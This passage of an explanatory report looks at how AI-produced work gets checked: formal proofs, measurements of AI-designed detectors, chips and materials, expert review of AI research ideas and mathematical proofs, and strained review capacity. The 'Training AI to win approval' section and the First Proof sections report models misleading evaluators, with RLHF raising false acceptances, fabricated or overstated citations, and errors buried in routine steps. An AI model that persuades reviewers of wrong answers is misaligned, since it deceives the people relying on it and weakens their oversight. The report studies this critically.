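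A more recent case is lean-zip, a version of zlib that AI agents wrote in Lean. De Moura presented it as an example of AI proving code correct. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte gives back the original. A program that returned the data unchanged both times would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip passed zlib's test suite, which makes that kind of failure unlikely.

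*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. A programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked it to look for faults. Claude ran the program on about 106 million fuzzed inputs in roughly 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults outside that code.

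The first bug was in the unverified code that opens ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking whether the size was plausible. A 156-byte archive whose header listed an enormous file size made the program run out of memory and stop.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but its arithmetic wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total of 2⁶⁴ + 23 wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and let the program write far more than that. This fault affected every version of Lean up to then. The theorem about lean-zip was still true, but anyone relying on it also had to assume that the runtime worked.

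Cryptography provides a longer record. Code from HACL\*, a verified library, runs in Firefox and Linux. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), by one of the library's developers, reviews nine years of its bugs. Twice, the specification was wrong, and the team had to change the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, little more than 1% of the total. Some of these bugs appeared only on types of computer that the team had not tested.

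People can easily mistake a partly verified library for a fully verified one. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, the company where Bhargavan works. Bhargavan replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, the main library involved, and that the known faults were in unverified parts. They could both be right, but a fault in unverified code can still leak a user's data. Cryspen has since started to describe more precisely what its proofs cover.

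A program can also reveal a secret while giving only correct answers. Suppose it checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. An attacker could time its replies to work out how many letters were correct. The seL4 proof of confidentiality does not cover leaks through timing. Cryptographers try to write code that takes the same time whatever the secret is, but Bhargavan warns that compilers sometimes undo this when they optimise the code.

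Engineers therefore still test verified programs, mainly to check what the proofs assume. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified program that checks safety proofs inside Linux. Its developers fuzzed it and another checker for the same job with 64 million altered proofs. Keel never crashed or misused memory, which supports the developers' assumptions about the compiler and the computer's memory. The same inputs exposed at least five bugs in the other checker.

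### Which programs can people specify?

Formal verification is most useful when people can define a correct result precisely and the definition is much simpler than the program. For example, a compiled program should behave like its source code, and a fast encryption program should give the same result as the cipher's mathematical formula. A parser should never misuse memory, whatever file it receives, and many file formats have a published standard for the parser to follow.

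Other programs have no exact definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that the manual for the programming language Python has little detail on unusual cases. In practice, CPython, the standard program for running Python, defines the language. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean, test each version against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and write proofs about it. By November, 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, had passed review, and the work had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

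Finding bugs this way doesn't show that the rest of the program is correct. Tolmach and Klaus make this point in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) about a similar project at Anthropic, which led to 16 proposed fixes. They think the hard part is now choosing the specification and the assumptions, though they work for a verification company.

In ordinary applications, proof usually covers only part of the work. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes how a developer built a complete blogging website in Lean and proved a few of its properties. Most of the work was ordinary engineering, and test suites defined what the site had to do. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, divides the work in a similar way. People decide what the software should do and what would make it a pleasure to use, proofs cover correctness where possible,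 and tests cover the rest.

An engineer can prove that every button on a screen works from the keyboard, but not that people will like the layout. Similarly, a shop can prove that its program gives free delivery on exactly the orders that meet its £50 minimum, but it has to see what customers do to find out whether £50 is a sensible amount.

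## In which other sciences did measurement settle the matter, and where did it mislead?

A proof can show what a program will do, but scientists have to measure how a new instrument or material behaves, as biologists do with protein structures. A measurement settles an AI system's claim only if it is independent of that system and correctly interpreted. When AI systems began to tell men from women in photographs of the eye, patient records provided an easy independent check. The A-Lab, a robot laboratory in California, had X-ray measurements of the new materials it reported in 2023, but critics concluded that its software had misread the measurements.

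### Detectors that exist only in simulation

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected one in 2015, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to search for more sensitive designs. They began with a template, a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to 463 adjustable numbers, such as each mirror's reflectivity and the distances between parts. A mirror that lets all the light through might as well not be there, so changing the numbers can also change the layout. Their program, Urania, then repeated these steps:

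1. Choose a design from a pool of thousands, favouring the better ones.
2. Adjust its numbers to improve its simulated sensitivity, with penalties for too much light passing through a mirror or reaching the light detector.
3. Remove parts that make no difference, and add the simpler design to the pool.

Urania is an optimisation program rather than a chatbot or neural network, though its developers describe the work as AI. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found some 50 detector designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a next-generation detector designed by people. For a fair comparison, the researchers had also used a computer to optimise Voyager's settings.

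Physicists couldn't tell from the layouts whether the designs were any good. Rana Adhikari, one of the researchers, had led the team that optimised LIGO's design. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari thought the first results "looked like alien things" and would have called one of the designs ridiculous if a student had proposed it. The team needed months to understand it. It sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before the light reached the detector. This probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

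The largest predicted gain is for signals from neutron stars that have just merged. The best design is on average 4.1 times as sensitive to them as the optimised Voyager, so it could detect the same event 4.1 times as far away. It would therefore cover 4.1³ times as much space and detect about 69 times as many events. But the researchers gave up half of that sensitivity to get a simpler version they could explain, which would detect about an eighth as many events as the best design. Adhikari told Quanta that the AI's ideas would have improved LIGO's sensitivity by 10 or 15%. By the same calculation, LIGO would have detected a third to a half more events.

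Finesse, the standard program for simulating such detectors, calculated all of these gains. Urania also used Finesse to score designs during the search, so it could find designs that do well only because of a gap in the simulation. Finesse calculated the sensitivity at 100 frequencies in the target range. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer, Urania produced designs with very narrow peaks in sensitivity at exactly those frequencies.

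The researchers also calculated the noise from heat in the mirror coatings and found it unacceptably high in designs with very short spaces between mirrors. They reran the optimisation with a minimum spacing of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres, because a longer space allows a wider beam, which is less affected by the jitter of any one spot on the mirror. Even so, the general-purpose design needs better coatings than Voyager's to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

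*Generative Optical Design*, a Caltech Experimental Gravity page by Adhikari's group, lists effects that the search still leaves out, including heat vibrations in the wires that hold the mirrors, noise from the controls that keep the mirrors aligned, and instabilities in which the light makes the mirrors vibrate. Adding these effects could change which designs rank highest. Some beam splitters would also need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1%, although operators could correct many manufacturing errors by retuning the detector.

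A newer search method is faster but has the same limitation. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained a neural network to imitate Finesse, used it to find promising designs, and then checked them with Finesse. This check catches the network's mistakes, but it can't reveal an effect that Finesse leaves out. Small errors could matter a lot, because changing a single setting can change a detector's predicted properties by up to ten orders of magnitude. Nobody will know whether one of these detectors can run stably and reach the predicted sensitivity until somebody builds it, or at least tests its unusual parts in a laboratory.

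Smaller experiments are much easier to test. Mario Krenn's group had used similar software to look for a way to entangle, or link the measurements of, two particles of light that had never met. The result looked nothing like the method physicists had used since the 1990s, and Krenn told Quanta, "I was convinced that it must be wrong." A separate mathematical analysis suggested that it would work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University confirmed this by building the experiment.

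### Wireless chips that look random

A chip is far cheaper to make than a four-kilometre detector, so engineers can measure some of their AI-designed chips directly. In December 2024 engineers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology published a method for designing wireless chips with AI. At the high frequencies these chips use, the shape of the metal on the chip largely determines what happens to a signal. Engineers normally combine shapes whose behaviour they understand, such as coils and straight lines. The AI starts from the behaviour the engineers want and works backwards to a pattern of metal.

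Even a grid of 64 × 64 squares, each with or without metal, has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible patterns, or about 10¹²³³. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the Princeton work, says the resulting structures look random and "Humans cannot really understand them", Live Science reports. Design work that took highly skilled engineers weeks now takes hours, according to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*.

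Engineers can check a pattern with a field simulation, which calculates how electric and magnetic fields spread through the metal. They then make the chip, feed a signal into one connection and measure what comes out of the others. This measurement doesn't involve the AI. The chips Sengupta's team made performed better than existing designs.

*Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026), from a separate project, reports detailed measurements of three chips designed by a similar method. Each chip is meant to split a signal into two equal halves, a quarter of a cycle (90°) apart. Across its working range of 10 to 20 gigahertz, the first chip lost less than 1.4 decibels (about 28% of the signal's power) and kept the halves within 2° of the target offset. The other two chips, for frequencies up to 60 gigahertz, did about as well. The engineers had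 to calculate and remove the effect of resistors built into the chips, so even these measurements involved some interpretation.

Electronics Online notes that the AI can add elements that don't work, so people still have to check and correct its designs. A few good chips don't show how often the method fails, because engineers choose which designs to manufacture, usually after simulating them.

Results obtained before a device is manufactured need particular care. Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, used AI to design radio filters for circuit boards. They report that the designs missed their targets by 0.77 decibels on average, give or take 1.28, so some must have missed by much more. But these errors are based on another neural network's predictions of how each filter would behave. If that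 network is wrong about an unusual layout, the filter can fail even though its predicted error is small.

When a chip fails, engineers can tell little about why from its layout. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) examines whether language models could interpret such layouts and repair the ones that fail.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors couldn't do this, but researchers could easily check many thousands of the network's answers at once, because each photograph came with a record of the patient's sex.

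The network had an AUC of 0.97, which means that if it were given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, both chosen at random, it would rank them correctly 97% of the time. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) repeats the result as an accuracy of up to 97%, but accuracy is the share of single photographs that a model labels correctly, and it is often lower than the AUC.

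The records showed that the network was right about the people in that test, but other researchers still had to repeat the work. Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had. In 2021, for *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a new model on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%, but that its accuracy fell to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The drop was larger for one sex (from 83.6% to 72.2%) than for the other (from 88.8% to 83.9%).

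*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.80 on 135,667 photographs from a varied group of hospital patients. With three-dimensional scans of the retina, the AUC was 0.90. All of these results are far better than guessing, so the basic finding holds up, but the original 0.97 is a poor guide to how well such a model would do in an ordinary clinic.

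One reason to test a model on photographs from other hospitals is that patient records can't show how it reached its answers. Suppose a hospital had photographed most of its male patients with one camera and most of its female patients with another. A model could identify patients' sex there by recognising the camera, and the records would confirm most of its answers, but it would fail at a hospital with only one camera.

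Researchers have since found some differences between men's and women's retinas. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), photographs of women's retinas have more green and blue. The optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, is more oval in women, and one of the main arteries runs closer to the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A simple statistical model that used only measurements like these had an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. That is well below the AI's 0.97, but the two studies tested different people, so the difference doesn't show how much the AI can detect beyond these cues.

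It is also unclear whether the AI models use the same cues. Korot's model relied heavily on the area around the fovea, and Munk's study pointed to the optic disc. Knowing which area a model relies on doesn't reveal which features it uses there, and the 2026 study still describes those features as elusive.

### How A-Lab's software misread its X-rays

The A-Lab makes inorganic materials, such as metal oxides, by mixing powders and heating them. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes how it works:

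1. Calculations identify compounds that should be stable.
2. A language model trained on scientific papers proposes recipes.
3. Robots mix and heat the powders.
4. An instrument records how the product scatters X-rays, and machine-learning software works out which compounds are in it.
5. If a recipe fails, the system uses the result to propose a better one.

In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in 2024 and concluded that none of the 41 was new. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises their reasons. About two-thirds of the compounds were probably known materials with partly disordered atoms, whereas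 the calculations had predicted ordered crystals. Other scientists had already reported most of the rest.

To see how software can confuse the two, imagine a crystal made of flat layers of atoms, 2 Å apart. In the predicted version, layers of metal A alternate with layers of metal B. In the disordered version, every layer contains the same random mixture of A and B. X-rays of wavelength λ produce a bright line at an angle of 2θ, where

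λ = 2d sin θ

and d is the distance after which the pattern of layers repeats. The disordered crystal repeats every 2 Å, so X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 Å produce a line at about 45°. The ordered crystal repeats only every 4 Å, because the next layer of A is two layers away. It produces the same line at 45° and an extra one at about 22°.

Software that only checks whether the measured lines fit the ordered crystal can easily miss that an expected line is absent. The extra line can also be very faint. X-rays scatter from electrons, so the line's brightness depends roughly on the square of the difference between the two metals' electron counts. Iron has 26 electrons and cobalt has 27, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. Di Gianluca and colleagues write that the only way to judge disorder from such data is to fit both an ordered and a disordered model and compare them.

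The A-Lab's X-ray measurements were independent of its predictions, but their interpretation was not, because the same automated system chose a compound, tried to make it and assessed whether the synthesis had worked. Repeating the measurement would not have helped, since the software would have made the same mistake again.

As with Lean's kernels, a second check helps little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong results. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of wrong results will get past both, but if neither detects mixed-up atoms, the full 10% may.

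### What the A-Lab team corrected

In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and independent reviewers had checked this work. They confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and removed the other four because the X-ray data alone were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and changed "novel" in the original paper's title to "inorganic".

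The three counts answer different questions:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, 2023 | Compounds described as new | 41 of 58 |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Compounds new to science | 0 |
| Szymanski and colleagues, correction | Targets made that were new to the platform, including partly disordered versions | 36 of 57 |

In the correction, the A-Lab team concedes most of the argument about novelty. On identification, the two sides still disagree about whether a disordered version of a compound counts as the same compound. Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material. That seems the better standard for testing predictions, because the calculations predict an exact arrangement of atoms, and scientists who screen the databases for superconductors or magnets rely on that arrangement. But the A-Lab showed that robots can plan and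 carry out this kind of chemistry with little help.

### Most predicted materials still don't form as predicted

By 2026 public databases listed hundreds of thousands of compounds that calculations predict to be stable. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall ingredients has lower energy. Di Gianluca and colleagues, at the University of Florida, tested 34 such predictions. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, then interpreted the X-ray patterns by comparing ordered and disordered models. This is what formed:

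| Result | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture of the same elements | 1 |
| Several other materials instead | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Only three of the six compounds in the first row were clearly new. Scientists had already reported two others, and the sixth closely resembled a known material. One of the three new compounds, made of gadolinium, platinum and germanium, matched the prediction in one database but not the prediction in the database the suggestion came from.

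One of the disordered compounds contained hafnium, molybdenum and iridium. If the molybdenum and iridium atoms had been in their predicted places, the X-ray pattern would have had a line at 23.6°, but there was none. In two compounds containing iron and cobalt, the team could not tell whether those atoms were ordered, probably because the two elements scatter X-rays so similarly.

Chemists could avoid some of these failures by first checking compounds with an existing model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's ingredients alone. It gave a chance above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that formed disordered versions, compared with 18–20% for the three new compounds. The model is less useful against other failures, since some compounds with a chance of about 1% broke up into several materials.

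Success also depends heavily on which predictions people choose to test. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from a family chemists already understood well. Another group tried 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none. *Generative design of inorganic materials* still describes automated experiments at scale as an open challenge, especially for materials that need high temperatures or several steps.

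Even careful researchers can mistake a known material for a new one. The Florida team had used the databases to screen out compounds that scientists had already made, but a later, more thorough search of the literature found papers on three of the 34, including a compound of yttrium, tin and copper that one database still labelled "theoretical". In another case, an AI system proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and researchers made a disordered form of it, which chemists had first made in 1971.

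## How well do experts judge AI work by reading alone?

When an AI output comes without a measurement, test or formal proof to show whether it is correct, someone has to judge it by reading. Researchers have studied how well people do this with research proposals, proofs in ordinary language, short answers and programs. Readers did worst when they had to predict how something would turn out or had only a few minutes.

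### Research ideas that lost their lead

A group at Stanford University first asked experts to rate written research ideas without telling them which came from people and which from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, for example to make them less biased or better at maths. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel and gave them higher scores overall.

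In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the higher-rated ideas led to better research. They recruited 43 researchers, let each choose some topics, and then randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the projects from 1 to 10, with four or five reviews for each.

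| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every measure before anyone tried them, but lower on all of them afterwards. Their scores fell further, and this difference in decline was statistically significant on all four measures. With only 43 projects, the differences in final scores could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse.

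Reviewers of the written proposals often assumed that a method would work, or said that their opinion depended on the results. Reviewers who saw the results could tell that one AI idea for making a model more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, and that another AI idea needed a lot of computing. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

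Some AI proposals were also too ambitious for a three-month project. One called for recruiting native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judges. Researchers made the same change to five other AI ideas, but Si and colleagues got the same result when they left out all six.

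Another possible explanation is that people worked less hard on the AI ideas, since they spent 94 hours on them on average, compared with 113 on the human ones. But reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

On most measures, a proposal's first score correlated only weakly with its later one. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to lead to results rated less exciting. Both sets of scores came from people reading, so neither measures quality exactly, but the second set of readers had experimental results to consider.

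### Ten problems with secret answers

Unlike a research proposal, a complete proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. In February 2026, a group of 11 mathematicians tested AI systems on ten problems from their own unpublished research. Each problem had a known proof of about five pages or less, which the group kept encrypted until February 13 (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Because a problem can have several correct proofs, an expert has to read the AI's proof, not just compare it with the known one.

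OpenAI posted attempts at all ten First Proof problems on February 14. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that by February 20 it no longer believed its proof of problem 2 was correct.

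Google DeepMind ran two versions of its mathematics agent, Aletheia. Both answered the same six problems and gave no solution to the other four. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report what experts thought of the answers. Neither company had a proof of problem 1 or 3 that it considered likely to be right. These were the verdicts on the rest:

| Problem | OpenAI | Aletheia, version A | Aletheia, version B |
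|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First thought correct, then incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Probably correct | No solution | No solution |
| 5 | Probably correct | Correct | Misread the question |
| 6 | Probably correct | No solution | No solution |
| 7 | Not on the list of likely successes | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Not on the list of likely successes | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
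| 9 and 10 | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |

The experts accepted eight of Aletheia's 12 answers unanimously and a ninth by a majority. The table isn't a fair comparison of the companies, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry and picked the best of several attempts, whereas Aletheia worked without help. Each company also collected the opinions on its own proofs, and some of the experts Google used were partly affiliated with the company.

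Version A's answer to problem 7 shows how a wrong proof can look right. It relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, which for the surface of a solid is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Swapping every point with the one directly opposite pairs up the corners, the edges and the faces, so all three counts must be even, and so must the result. But an infinite space has no finite counts to pair up, so the rule needs extra conditions, which the proof never established. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls this error "highly concealed".

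### A dispute about "minor revisions"

Problem 8 is to determine whether a certain kind of angular surface in four-dimensional space can always be smoothed. Three specialists accepted version B's answer before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google had doubts, so Feng and colleagues asked more people. In the end, three of four specialists and two of three mathematicians from neighbouring fields accepted it. The other two considered it incomplete.

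The proof smoothed the surface near each corner and then had to extend the smoothing along the edges. None of the seven experts found an error, but most thought parts of the argument were sketchy. They disagreed about whether a proof with so little detail met the standard Google's team had chosen, "publishable after minor revisions".

The organisers defined this standard more precisely for a second round in June 2026. A flaw was minor if the referee was so confident that an expert could repair it that nobody would need to check the repair. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 referees read 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten new problems. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors rated 5 solutions as essentially flawless, 12 as needing minor revisions and 3 as needing major revisions,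 and rejected 19.

Referees still disagreed sometimes under the new rule. They debated whether to reject one solution or ask for major revisions, though either verdict meant it failed. Scientific American reported that some answers were close to the pass mark, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

### Where the mistakes were

Terence Tao says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasising the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. The First Proof referees found that AI systems often explained routine steps at length and rushed through the hardest one. Sometimes the systems called the hard step "standard", or cited a paper that didn't contain the result they needed.

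In its answer to problem 4 of the second round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to a paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem, as all three referees noticed.

The same model made a subtler mistake in problem 5, about an equation with random disturbances. Its proof needed a property to hold everywhere, but the result it cited guaranteed the property only "almost everywhere". For example, a number x chosen at random between 0 and 1 will almost certainly not be exactly ½, so the statement "x is not ½" is true almost everywhere, but false at ½. The referees caught the mistake, but the organisers thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding it.

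Reading could also leave a question open. In problem 8 of the second round, a system called ProofCouncil presented a key claim as a known fact and cited two papers for it, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the claim and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

The people who set the problems had already solved them, which gave the referees an advantage they wouldn't have with an open problem. Two of the 39 solutions, for instance, were attempted proofs of the opposite of the right answer, which is much easier to notice if you know the answer. First Proof also doesn't measure how many mistakes the referees missed, because it had no later check, such as a formal proof, to compare with their verdicts.

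### A day and a half per proof

The 30 referees in June met for two days to judge 39 solutions, each supposed to be no more than 12 pages long. That allowed about a day and a half of expert work per solution, whereas reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told the magazine that grading AI proofs was "kind of a painful, thankless task". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced all ten of its solutions for $117.

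Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the solutions to 42% of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. At the referees' rate, reading one solution to each of the other 216 or so problems would take about 330 days, and probably more if those solutions are longer. Within four days of the release, 14 papers had needed repairs, in addition to the three that OpenAI withdrew.

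Experts don't always reach a firm verdict on the first reading. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system's solution to an open problem contributed by one of its developers. Three outside experts judged the argument "likely correct". The developer and the experts later verified most of it while preparing a follow-up paper.

AI systems can save readers a lot of time by not submitting proofs they can't complete. To encourage this, the organisers gave negative marks for wrong answers in the third round, in October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Siege, based on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems and got three right.

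The best systems also had far fewer wrong answers to catch. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and each problem was solved by at least one system. But the best systems' solutions were still unpleasant to read. The referees gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers a negative average score for explanation quality, and thought only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

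### Training AI to win approval

The way companies train AI systems may make mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. People can only reward what looks right to them, so a model can score better either by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

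Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happened. They asked people to judge answers a model gave before and after this training, typically with 3 to 10 minutes for each, and compared the verdicts with the known right answers. The model's tasks were answering questions about long texts and writing programs.

Training didn't make the model better at either task, but it made people more likely to believe its answers, even though nobody had told it to mislead them. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

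These were models from 2024, but models from 2026 still made convincing mistakes in First Proof. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, writes that the models exaggerate the results they cite or bury a crucial error in a tedious calculation, and quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying, "The models are not very honest." First Proof didn't compare the same model before and after RLHF, so it can't show whether this training caused the problem. Some newer systems also admit failure. In June, they openly described several of the rejected solutions as incomplete, which made those solutions much easier to judge.

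### Do these studies exaggerate the problem?

The figures from Wen and colleagues probably overstate how often careful experts would be fooled, because participants had only three minutes to check a program. They may still be a reasonable guide to everyday use, since people often read an AI's answer for a few minutes at most before acting on it. In the study of research ideas, reviewers of the finished projects spent an average of 52 minutes on each review. With more time, reviewers of the original proposals might have noticed some of the missing comparisons, but they couldn't have known how the experiments would turn out.

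Some readers were also judging work outside their speciality. Reviewers of the finished research projects rated their familiarity with the topic at 3.2 out of 5 on average. Specialist knowledge helps, as the "almost everywhere" mistake shows, but specialists don't always agree. Those who read Aletheia's answer to problem 8 were split much as the mathematicians from neighbouring fields were.

The samples are also small. Ten problems are too few to give a reliable success rate for mathematics in general, and the 43 research projects covered one narrow kind of AI research. A small sample makes a result less certain but doesn't by itself exaggerate the problem, so another 43 projects could show a larger or smaller fall in scores.

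Experts also struggle to judge human work. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had independent committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23–26% of them. Some of the disagreement about AI work is therefore ordinary disagreement between reviewers. But this can't explain why scores fell so much more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, since the same kind of reviewers scored both.

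### Strategy, policy and research direction

For some outputs, reading is still the main check before people have to act. A company that asks an AI system whether to enter a new market can check the figures in the answer, but it can't see how the alternative would have turned out, as with the city's water plan. The study of research ideas is relevant because a business strategy also depends on a prediction that something will work. But the study tested small technical projects, so applying its results to business strategy is a guess.

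Governments can sometimes test policy advice. If an AI system recommends a new way to help people find work, a government could record what experts expect, then try the recommendation in half of its job centres, chosen at random. It would learn whether the policy worked and how well the experts had judged the advice. This is much harder for a decision that affects a whole country at once, such as joining a trade agreement. Neither First Proof nor the study of research ideas tested policy advice.

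The evidence about research direction is more direct but covers only small steps. Si and colleagues tested ideas that one person could try within three months, not the choice of what a whole field should work on for ten years. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall mix of AI ideas with the mix in papers by human researchers. This comparison can reveal what AI systems tend to overlook, but an unusual idea may be better or worse than the usual ones.

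In mathematics, the organisers of First Proof consider finding good questions and concepts at least as important as proving theorems. In June they wrote that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can find such questions and concepts. The value of a new concept can take decades to become clear. In 1982, Richard Hamilton introduced Ricci flow, an equation describing how shapes change over time. Referees could check his theorems then, but Grigori Perelman didn't use the equation to prove the Poincaré conjecture until 20 years later.

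## Do the checks keep up as AI systems grow stronger?

A check that works well on one output can fall behind when thousands arrive at once. In the autumn of 2026, this happened to a website for scientific papers, a computer science conference and maintainers of free software. Over the same period, AI systems also made some kinds of checking much less work.

### More papers, the same moderators

arXiv is a free website where scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. It received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years, and the second took only about two.

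Before papers appear on arXiv, volunteer moderators judge whether they are of scholarly interest and meet the site's standards, which is much quicker than confirming that their results are right. Even this quicker check became too much for the moderators. September's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Gault (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small group of authors sends in many poor papers, and good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

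On October 1 arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month. It still received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap applies to each author, so it can't stop growth from more people submitting, though the total might have been higher without it. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have rather than how much science people are doing. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools.

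### Seventeen papers for every committee member

At the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a committee of experts chooses the papers. About 800 papers competed for places at each of the 2025 and 2026 conferences. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers.

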